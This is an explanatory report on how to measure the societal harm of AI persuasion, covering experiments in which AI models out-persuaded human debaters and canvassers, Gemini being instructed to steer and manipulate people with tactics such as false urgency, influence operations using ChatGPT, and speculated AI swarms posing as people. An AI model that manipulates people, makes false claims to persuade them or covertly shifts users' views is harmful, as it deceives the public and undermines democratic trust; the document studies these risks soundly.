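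The models also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

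Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

Comparing AI with human experts comes close to measuring uplift, because a campaign that wants to change minds could hire people instead of using a model. By this measure, AI adds roughly 4 to 6 points per conversation over a debater. The comparison leaves out cost, which may matter more. It also covers only typed conversations between strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be far more persuasive than either a debater or a model.

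### What people do with their money

The same researchers then tested behaviour. They gave participants a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

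The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

This is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale, because the participants gave up real money. But the amount was small and they had only just received it. Someone who gives away 50 pence of a bonus might still refuse to send a stranger £500 from her savings.

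A model that is good at changing opinions may be less good at changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects on opinions and behaviour were not correlated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A developer that tested only for changes in opinion could therefore misidentify its most dangerous model.

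### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations.

In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

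A single conversation in January would therefore do little to help a candidate in November. Someone trying to swing an election would do better to wait until the last few days, when even a temporary change of mind could decide a vote.

The small effect that participants still reported many months later is some evidence that they changed their minds. Sceptics of these experiments suspect that participants give the answer they think the researchers want, which would explain a change of 13 points straight after a conversation but is a less likely explanation for a difference that lasts for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every week.

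### Trying to manipulate and succeeding at it

All of these results concern *efficacy*, which is whether a model changes minds, rather than *propensity*, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. A model could try these tactics constantly without changing minds, or change minds without using any of the tactics that testers look for.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. King's account of harmful manipulation draws on its nine studies, and Google uses the same method to test models against its exploratory manipulation threshold. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the United States and India. Each considered a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two dietary supplements.

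Participants first stated a preference. Some then read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to Gemini, which was secretly instructed to steer them toward one side. In some conversations Gemini was also told to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the rest it was told not to deceive anyone. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterward.

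The table shows the percentage of people who switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured, out of those who started on the other side. The percentages are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published participant counts.

| Subject | Read cards | Talked to AI with a hidden goal | Talked to AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
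| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was far more persuasive than the cards when the subject was investments, but without instructions to manipulate, it had no advantage on supplements. These differences are the basis for the finding King reported, that success on one subject does not predict success on another. A test of health advice alone would have missed the large effect on investments.

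The studies' design may explain some of the difference, however. The cards about supplements took the form of user reviews and were unusually persuasive, which made the AI look weaker by comparison. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The results therefore don't prove that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

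Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, though not always in the same direction. For example, Indian participants were less likely to become more confident in their existing views on policy and health, but more likely to commit to an action.

Effects on behaviour were generally smaller than effects on beliefs. Among people who discussed investments with the version of Gemini told to manipulate, 62% staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On public policy, 15% of people who talked to that version offered money to a campaign group, compared with 12% of those who read cards. This second difference could be due to chance.

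To measure propensity, the researchers used another language model to search Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal.

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who switched sides on public policy rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while blaming an outside group was associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

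The count of tactics is also uncertain. The model that searched for them was about 95% accurate on a set of clear examples, but only 57% on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Even human judges often disagreed about whether a reply was manipulative.

Automated counts need no human participants, and a developer can repeat them for every new model, but they cannot replace experiments on people. None of the eight tactics covers the method that worked best in the British experiments, which was making many factual claims, some of them false. A model could therefore score well on propensity and still be extremely persuasive.

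Experiments on people also have an ethical limit, because researchers cannot try to ruin someone's savings or health to see whether a model could do it. Akbulut and colleagues instead used small, reversible choices, much as the biology trial used tasks that stood in for making a virus. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence.

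### Outside the experiment

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In the comparison with human experts, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, but a voter who receives an unexpected political message may delete it after two seconds.

Suppose a campaign offers a conversation to a million people and 5% of them complete one. If the AI shifts those people by 13 points, the average shift across the million is 0.65 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.1 points will remain months later. Even this calculation assumes that the people who accept are as persuadable as paid participants, although many may accept because they already agree.

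Some AI systems already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. They also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to hold text conversations with the public.

Real audiences also hear from the other side, but in most of these experiments, a participant heard one persuader argue for one position and then answered immediately. During an election, a voter might talk to one party's model on Monday and its rival's on Tuesday. If both are equally persuasive, their effects could largely cancel out, even though each would produce a large shift if tested alone.

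If only one party can afford the best model, its advantage could be much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access would not remove every imbalance, because the companies that build the models could still decide which positions the models will argue for.

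## How do researchers get from changed minds to harm to a society?

Experiments on persuasion usually end with a shift in attitudes. To estimate what that shift would do to an election, researchers need several more numbers, which they multiply together:

votes gained = people reached × share who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

People "engage" if they read the message or answer the chatbot. The effect is the percentage-point rise in the share of these people who would vote for the campaign's candidate.

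Suppose a campaign for a candidate reaches 1,000,000 people and 10% of them engage. It raises the candidate's support among those 100,000 people by 3 percentage points, or 3,000 votes. If 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, the campaign gains 1,200 votes.

The final link is whether the extra votes change the election result. An extra 1,200 votes put the candidate in office if she would otherwise have lost by 800, but not if she would have lost by 80,000. In an electorate of 3 million, 1,200 votes are 0.04%, which is too small a share for any opinion poll to detect, even when it decides the election.

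### What a persuaded voter costs

A message can persuade only people who receive it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that most experiments don't test whether people would receive a message, because researchers pay participants to read or watch it. They tried to measure both how many people receive a message and how many of those it persuades, and to express the result as a cost per persuaded voter.

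In the first experiment, some people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Claude and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, which covered three issues, a newer model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

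These results look weak compared with those of the later experiments in which AI easily beat champion debaters. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the later models wrote in a single reply.

To find out what it costs to start a conversation, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They got 55 conversations for about $200. They then offered $1 for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that offer (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

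| Method | Price | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated votes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 per conversation | 5 points | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 per conversation | 5 points | $53 | 57,000, if 130 million adults saw it |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 points | $48 | 5,500, from all 110,000 American users |
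| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 per view | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 from a month's campaign |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its experimental size and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. They had asked 12 experts how much of the video advertisement's effect would survive outside an experiment, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. With the median figure, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its experimental size, the chatbot with the unpaid Meta invitation would cost about $530 per persuaded voter.

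Chen and colleagues acknowledge both choices, and say that the people they recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. The word "voter" is also imprecise here, because participants changed their view of a policy and nobody observed how they voted. Voters in real elections have shifted less when the subject was a candidate.

The dollar figures in the table measure campaign spending, not harm. They are closer to a measure of uplift, since a chatbot adds to the danger only if it wins votes more cheaply than advertisements do or reaches people advertisements miss. By that standard, Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, though they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

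### The least certain links

The published evidence allows a rough comparison of how far each link could vary.

| Link | Low figure | High figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 0.9% of people who saw a paid invitation (counting those who wrote at least two messages) | 100% of people who agree to join an experiment | About 110 |
| Share of the experimental effect that survives in real life | 1% (lowest expert estimate) | 60% (highest expert estimate) | 60 |
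| Immediate effect in experiments | About 4 points (American presidential candidates) | About 13 points (policies) | About 3 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% after five to ten months | 57% after five weeks | About 4 |

The 57% is Chen and colleagues' average across three questions about immigration. On the question about college fees alone, less than 40% of the effect lasted, so persistence varied by question even within one experiment.

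Most experiments measure the two links with the smallest ranges. The range for engagement is wide partly because channels differ, and a campaign can learn its own engagement rate within a day by running an advertisement. The range for real-life effects mostly reflects a lack of knowledge, since it comes from the guesses of 12 people. An experiment that pays its participants cannot narrow it.

No such range exists for how changed minds affect an election's outcome, because a developer testing a model in March cannot know how close the vote in November will be.

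### Following the message instead of the audience

Investigators usually discover a covert campaign when it is already under way, and they have no record of what its audience believed beforehand. Nimmo (2020), then head of investigations at the social media analysis company Graphika, therefore proposed in *The Breakout Scale* to track how far a message travels from where the operation planted it. A "breakout" happens when people unconnected with the operation carry its message to a new audience.

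| Category | How far the message has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, then fell silent within a couple of hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | A pro-Chinese spam network used hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
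| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories, before the press reported them |
| Four | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from an Iranian operation's fake website |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | The actor Woody Harrelson shared a false claim about 5G phone networks and COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Senior officials of America's Democratic Party resigned after Russian military intelligence stole the party's emails and leaked them |

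Nimmo preferred this to counting viewers. News outlets had reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that ran fake accounts. That figure includes people who may never have noticed the posts, and it doesn't cover other platforms.

But the scale measures *potential* impact, as Nimmo says. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people at one of them to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still places the operation in Category Six, because an investigator who discovered the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. That makes sense for deciding which campaign to deal with first, but it means the top category can include an event that did almost no harm.

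The categories are also only a ranking, so they cannot be added up. Category Four is not twice as bad as Category Two, and nobody can say how many Category One operations would equal one in Category Five. An analyst therefore could not use the categories in the expected-harm formula that works for pathogens and ransomware.

### What the threat reports have found

OpenAI rates the covert campaigns it finds among ChatGPT users on Nimmo's scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in 2024, scored above Category Two. Several campaigns in 2026 scored higher.

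| Report | Operation | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone", aimed at Argentina | Four, low end | Regional news sites appear to have published some of its articles |
| February 2026 | "No Bell", aimed at Africa | Four, low end | African news sites published its articles |
| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs", critical of US policy | One | Its posts stayed on one platform and drew little or no response |
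| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Three, low end | Some real users on several platforms responded |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", social media comments | Two | The comments drew little response |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", articles | Four | About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 articles |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", aimed at Latin America | Five | Politicians in several countries commented |

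An operation can rank in a higher category than one with a larger following. The "Trolling Stone" operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentina had arrested. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The Burke Institute's operators ran Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), but their operation ranks lower because it did not reach the mainstream press.

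"Dark Clark" is the first Category Five operation that OpenAI has disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* traces it to Russia. Its operators ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

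WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a scheme that shows how a message can spread. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

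This is impressive reach for a stunt at a school, but it is little evidence of what AI contributed, because a category describes how far the whole operation spread. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and fakes made with AI were a minority of the work. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* adds that the methods of both October operations largely resembled those used before generative AI.

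The operators' own reports are also unreliable evidence of impact, and anyone who relied on them would overestimate it. The operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had nothing to do with them.

The rise from Category Two to Category Five may also partly reflect which operations OpenAI caught, since it cannot watch people who run an open model on their own computers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the number and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats it as an open question whether those campaigns change public opinion.

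### What happened in 2016

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election is a rare case where researchers can compare how far a campaign spread with the effect it had. The agency had reached Category Six by May of that year. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for changes in the people who had seen its posts.

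The researchers used a panel that the polling company YouGov surveyed in April and October 2016 and again shortly after the election. The respondents roughly matched the voting-age public and allowed the researchers to link their answers to their Twitter accounts, according to New York University's *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race largely limited to strongly partisan Republicans* (2023). The researchers could then examine whether attitudes or votes changed differently among people with more exposure to the Russian accounts than among people with less.

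Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* (2023) reported no measurable change in attitudes, polarisation or voting. It also reported that the campaign had mainly reached a small group of users, most of them highly partisan Republicans. Even a large audience would have produced few extra votes, because most of the people who saw the posts already supported the candidate the campaign favoured.

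This is good evidence against the claim that Russian tweets swung large numbers of voters, but the study did not randomly assign people to see the posts, so some unmeasured difference between heavy and light users could have hidden an effect. The study also covered only Twitter, while the agency posted on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as well. It could not isolate the effect of the stolen Democratic emails, which most voters would have learned about from the news.

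A very small effect could also have escaped notice. In a survey of 2,000 people, a shift of 0.1 percentage points is two respondents, a much smaller change than chance alone would typically produce. In a state with 5 million voters, it is 5,000 votes, which is occasionally enough to decide a presidential election there. A null result can therefore rule out a landslide caused by propaganda much more easily than it can rule out a narrow win.

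The researchers add in their summary that the campaign "may still have had consequences". For example, people who believed Russia had chosen their president may have lost confidence in elections, whether or not the belief was true.

### Harms that a vote count misses

Loss of trust is one such harm. The International Burke Institute, which was fake, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copied from work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute also listed some of the Council's own experts without their agreement. Few people read the institute's posts, but a reader who learns that a respectable-looking institute was fake has some reason to doubt the next one, which may be genuine.

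Researchers can measure this kind of damage by showing people a mix of true and false reports and recording how many of each they believe. Suppose people believe 80% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones, and after a year of widely publicised forgeries they believe 60% and 20%. The gap is still 40 points, so they are no worse at telling true reports from false ones, and a test that counted only false beliefs would show an improvement. But they now reject twice as many true reports, so a useful measure of trust has to include true reports as well as false ones.

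It is harder to show what caused a fall in trust in newspapers or election officials. A scandal or a politician's speech can cause one, and every voter in a country lives through the same events, so researchers have no control group.

A campaign can also create a false impression of what other people think. The operators of "Trolling Stone" generated articles and then posted comments beneath them from several accounts, so that a single operation looked like a public debate. For example, 160 real residents on a local forum might be evenly divided over a new power station. If 40 fake residents join and all oppose it, opposition appears to be 60%. Even if no real resident changes their mind, a councillor who reads the forum might vote differently, and some supporters of the station might stop speaking up.

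*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI could make such deception much more convincing. The paper defines a swarm as many AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them by imitating human social behaviour. The pro-Chinese spam network in Nimmo's Category Two failed because only its own accounts replied to it. Agents that joined real conversations, remembered earlier ones and disagreed with one another over small points would be harder to ignore or recognise. The paper calls swarms a "potent accelerant" of efforts to manipulate whole populations, but says their ultimate impact is not predetermined.

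The operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 fall well short of this. People still ran them, and "Dark Clark" hired employees. But there are early signs of automation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese network that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond the network's own activity.

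Other campaigns aim to silence people. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes Chinese operations that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the evidence as a sign that Chinese police were putting a lot of money and staff into a long campaign against critics. The network in the June report asked ChatGPT for insults to post at a dissident known as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write personal attacks on him.

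If a campaign like this succeeds, the visible result is fewer posts. Suppose a journalist closes her account after receiving 3,000 threats. No message has spread to a new community, so the operation might stay in Category One, although her 200,000 readers have lost a source of news. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the related criticism that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral but has proved limited for others. Researchers could instead compare how often targets post before and after the harassment begins, but they would miss people who saw the harassment and never started writing.

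### Is attention still the bottleneck?

People who think the fears are overstated can point to most of this evidence. Only about one in 100 people who saw a paid invitation started talking to the chatbot. The Russian tweets of 2016 mostly reached committed partisans, and many of the operations that OpenAI has exposed had almost no real readers. AI makes messages cheaper to write, but writing was never the main expense, and a campaign would still have to get people to read its posts, however many it produced.

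Personalised conversation does not by itself remove this obstacle, because however persuasive it is, it cannot make a stranger start talking, as Chen and colleagues' advertisements showed. Those who hold the opposing view argue that people will talk at length to something that answers them. In experiments, conversation persuades better than a written message, but tailoring the argument to the individual adds very little.

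The obstacle is much smaller for anyone who can influence a chatbot that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If 1% of them asked about politics on a given day, they would have about 1.2 million political conversations. The researchers estimate that a campaign would have to show its paid invitation to 130 million American adults to get roughly as many. The chatbot users would also have chosen to ask about politics, and Chen and colleagues expect people to find chatbots more persuasive as they come to trust them.

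Swarms of AI agents might help outsiders get past the same obstacle by joining groups where people are already talking. The agents would still need accounts that platforms don't detect and group members who want to listen. It is unknown whether they could manage this at scale, but the low engagement with the "Bogus Bylines" comments suggests that it is not easy yet.

The attention bottleneck is therefore a good reason to doubt that a foreign government could swing an election with chatbots and fake accounts alone. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a company running a popular chatbot, or an insider who secretly changes the chatbot's behaviour, could swing one. Their campaign would need no advertisements or fake accounts for investigators to trace, and the Breakout Scale could miss it entirely because the message would never have to leave users' private conversations.

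## Can the harm of persuasion be stated in deaths or dollars after all?

Economists have linked persuasion to deaths in at least two well-known studies, and David Yanagizawa-Drott worked on both. One is about radio propaganda during the Rwandan genocide, and the other is about what two American television hosts told viewers about COVID-19. Other economists have estimated how much richer democracy makes a country, which gives a rough dollar cost for losing it. These estimates challenge the claim that the harm of persuasion can't be stated in deaths or dollars.

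### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government led a campaign that killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, urged listeners to exterminate the Tutsi and made it clear that nobody would punish the killers.

Simply comparing villages that could receive RTLM with villages that could not would be misleading, because the founders may have put their transmitters where hatred of the Tutsi was already strong, or where there were few Tutsi to attack. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, addressed this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. A hill might block the signal to one of two neighbouring villages that were equally far from a transmitter and alike in most other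 ways. He compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception had no detectable link to the other village characteristics he checked.

There are no reliable death counts by village, so he used the number of people local courts later prosecuted for genocidal violence, about 510,000 in all. Full reception raised that number by 62–69% compared with no reception. The government's own station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast much milder material, and its reception had no detectable effect. This suggests that RTLM's message mattered, not just access to a radio.

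RTLM's signal reached only about a fifth of the country (Yanagizawa 2009, an earlier draft), so the national effect was smaller. The published estimate is that RTLM caused 9.9% of participation, or about 51,000 of the people prosecuted. The broadcasts account for an estimated 29% of participation in militia violence but only 6.5% of participation in less organised violence. Most of the effect on militias came from reception in nearby villages, probably because militiamen who had heard the broadcasts recruited others.

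If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, though Yanagizawa-Drott calls this assumption "speculative". If militias had done all the killing, RTLM's 29% share of militia violence would imply 145,000 deaths. If they had done none of it, the figure would be 32,500. He cites evidence that militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing, so 50,000 may be too low. All three figures are far above both California's cutoff of 50 casualties and the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands", which is 2,000 deaths.

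Other researchers doubt that radio mattered so much. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and 85% said the radio had not led them to take part. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he also compared the dates when violence began with four possible maps of RTLM's range, and none fitted well. The killing started immediately in some regions, but only after two weeks or more in others. Straus concludes that the effect was "marginal but real".

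Straus's findings are more compatible with the 10% estimate than they first appear. A man recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM could truthfully say that the radio hadn't led him to kill. Straus also cites trial testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in the capital, whereas in Yanagizawa-Drott's data, which came from a government agency, it was ten times as powerful. This discrepancy could explain why at least one of Straus's maps fitted badly.

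Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. People elsewhere in the region often carried radios to work or listened together. In Rwanda, one militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

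Danning also tested whether data on radio reception helps predict where violence was worst. The statistical model identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it. He notes that an earlier analysis of whole communes, rather than villages, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing.

Neither objection shows that RTLM had no effect, and Danning doesn't claim that it had none. If people in villages without reception heard the broadcasts elsewhere, the comparison between villages would probably make the effect look too small. It could also make the effect look too large if reception was related to where people lived for some other reason. Something that caused a tenth of the violence might add very little to a forecast if most of the differences between villages had other causes. Comparing whole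 communes also leaves out the contrasts between neighbouring villages on which the original estimate depends.

The figure of 50,000 deaths is therefore shaky, but RTLM would still meet even OpenAI's cutoff unless the figure were more than 25 times too high.

### Two television hosts and a virus

Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson hosted consecutive evening programmes on Fox News that were unusually similar until January 2020. Then Carlson began warning his viewers about the new coronavirus, while Hannity largely ignored it or played it down until early March. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to study whether the hosts' opinions affected their viewers' health.

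In a survey of 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older, Hannity's viewers had started taking precautions four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's three days earlier, after adjustment for demographics and other viewing. Small delays matter early in an epidemic. If cases double every four days, a week's delay allows them to more than triple.

But people choose what to watch, and Hannity's viewers might have been less cautious anyway. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore looked for something that affected which programme people watched but was unrelated to their opinion of the hosts. In some places, more people have their televisions on during Hannity's hour, whatever is showing. If Fox News is also popular there, more of them will watch Hannity. The researchers multiplied the share of televisions on during that hour, excluding Hannity's viewers, by Fox's local share of the audience,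 excluding both Hannity's and Carlson's viewers. They used the result to predict how many more people would watch Hannity than Carlson.

Places where this accident of timing favoured Hannity had more COVID-19 cases and deaths. The dates support the explanation, because the two hosts' coverage began to converge in late February, the effect on cases levelled off in mid-March, and the effect on deaths did so two weeks later.

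This method works only if the timing affects the disease solely through how many people watch Hannity. Suppose people in one county get home later because many commute on crowded trains. More of them might turn on the television in time for Hannity, but they might also catch the virus on the train. Bursztyn and colleagues checked their measure against many local characteristics and found no such link, though they could not check unrecorded ones.

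*Information or misinformation during a pandemic* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, seems to parody the study by replacing the two hosts with Twitter personalities such as Nassim Taleb. The post highlights another strong assumption, that whatever pushes people towards one personality doesn't also change how much they hear from anyone else. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite mixed research on Fox News as a whole, with one study finding a significant effect on death rates and another producing an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

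The study compares one host's influence with the other's, so even if its findings are right, they don't give a death toll for Hannity's programme. To estimate one, researchers would have to decide what his viewers would have watched instead. The toll would be higher if the alternative were Carlson's programme than if it were a film.

### Lies that cost money

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lost roughly $136 billion in market value within minutes and regained nearly all of it almost as quickly.

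The temporary loss of $136 billion was more than 100 times California's $1 billion cutoff, though SB 53 wouldn't count it because the law excludes lost equity value. It was also a poor measure of harm. Investors who didn't trade lost nothing, and much of what others lost by selling at the bottom went to the people who bought their shares. The lasting damage was probably a tiny fraction of the temporary loss.

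Fraud is a better example because victims don't get their money back when the lie is exposed. Of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, more than $6.5 billion came from investment fraud, in which criminals typically persuade people to put money into something worthless. If AI increased investment fraud losses by about 15%, it would add $1 billion a year. An increase of $200 billion would be about 30 times the current investment fraud losses. The true losses are higher because these figures include only reported cases.

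Deception for money therefore fits a monetary threshold fairly well, at least when the rule allows separate thefts to be added together. But this doesn't help measure the harm of political persuasion in dollars, because a voter who believes a lie about a candidate has had no money stolen.

### What is a democracy worth?

An analyst can express political harm in dollars by estimating how much poorer a country would become if it lost its democracy. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% in the long run. According to their summary for ProMarket (2018), the data cover 1960 to 2010, and the gain takes roughly 30 years.

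Countries don't become democratic at random. If a dictatorship falls during a recession and the economy then recovers, a simple comparison would credit democracy with the recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's earlier economic path and for lasting differences between countries. They got similar results from a second method, which uses the fact that countries in the same region often gain or lose democracy in waves. A neighbour's revolution can help bring down a government for reasons that have little to do with that government's economic record. The researchers suggest that democracy helps by encouraging investment, schooling and economic reform, among other things.

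The size of the effect is still disputed. *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the academic literature as showing "at best weak results".

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900 and compares each country with a blend of others whose economies had previously moved in a similar way. It estimates that fifteen years after a populist took office, GDP per person was about 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. This figure does not measure the economic cost of a democratic breakdown, which is more extreme, because many populists govern democracies and leave when they lose an election.

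If democracy raised GDP from 100 to 120, losing democracy would take GDP back to 100, a fall of one-sixth. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the loss there would be about $5 trillion a year.

The calculation also needs a probability. Suppose an AI persuasion campaign has a 2% chance of winning an election for a candidate who would otherwise have lost, and that this candidate has a 5% chance of ending democracy. The campaign then adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a breakdown, and the expected long-run loss is $5 billion a year. The table shows how the expected loss changes with the probability and the size of the economic loss. The last column uses the 10% figure from the research on populism as a lower estimate.

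| Rise in the chance of breakdown | Expected yearly loss if GDP falls by one-sixth | Expected yearly loss if GDP falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 1 percentage point | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 percentage points | $200 billion | $120 billion |

If a breakdown happened, it would cost far more than either California's or OpenAI's figure, although California counts property damage, not lost income. The expected loss could be above or below both figures, depending mostly on a probability that nobody knows. The 2% and 5% in the example are invented. If each is ten times too high, the expected loss falls from $5 billion a year to $50 million.

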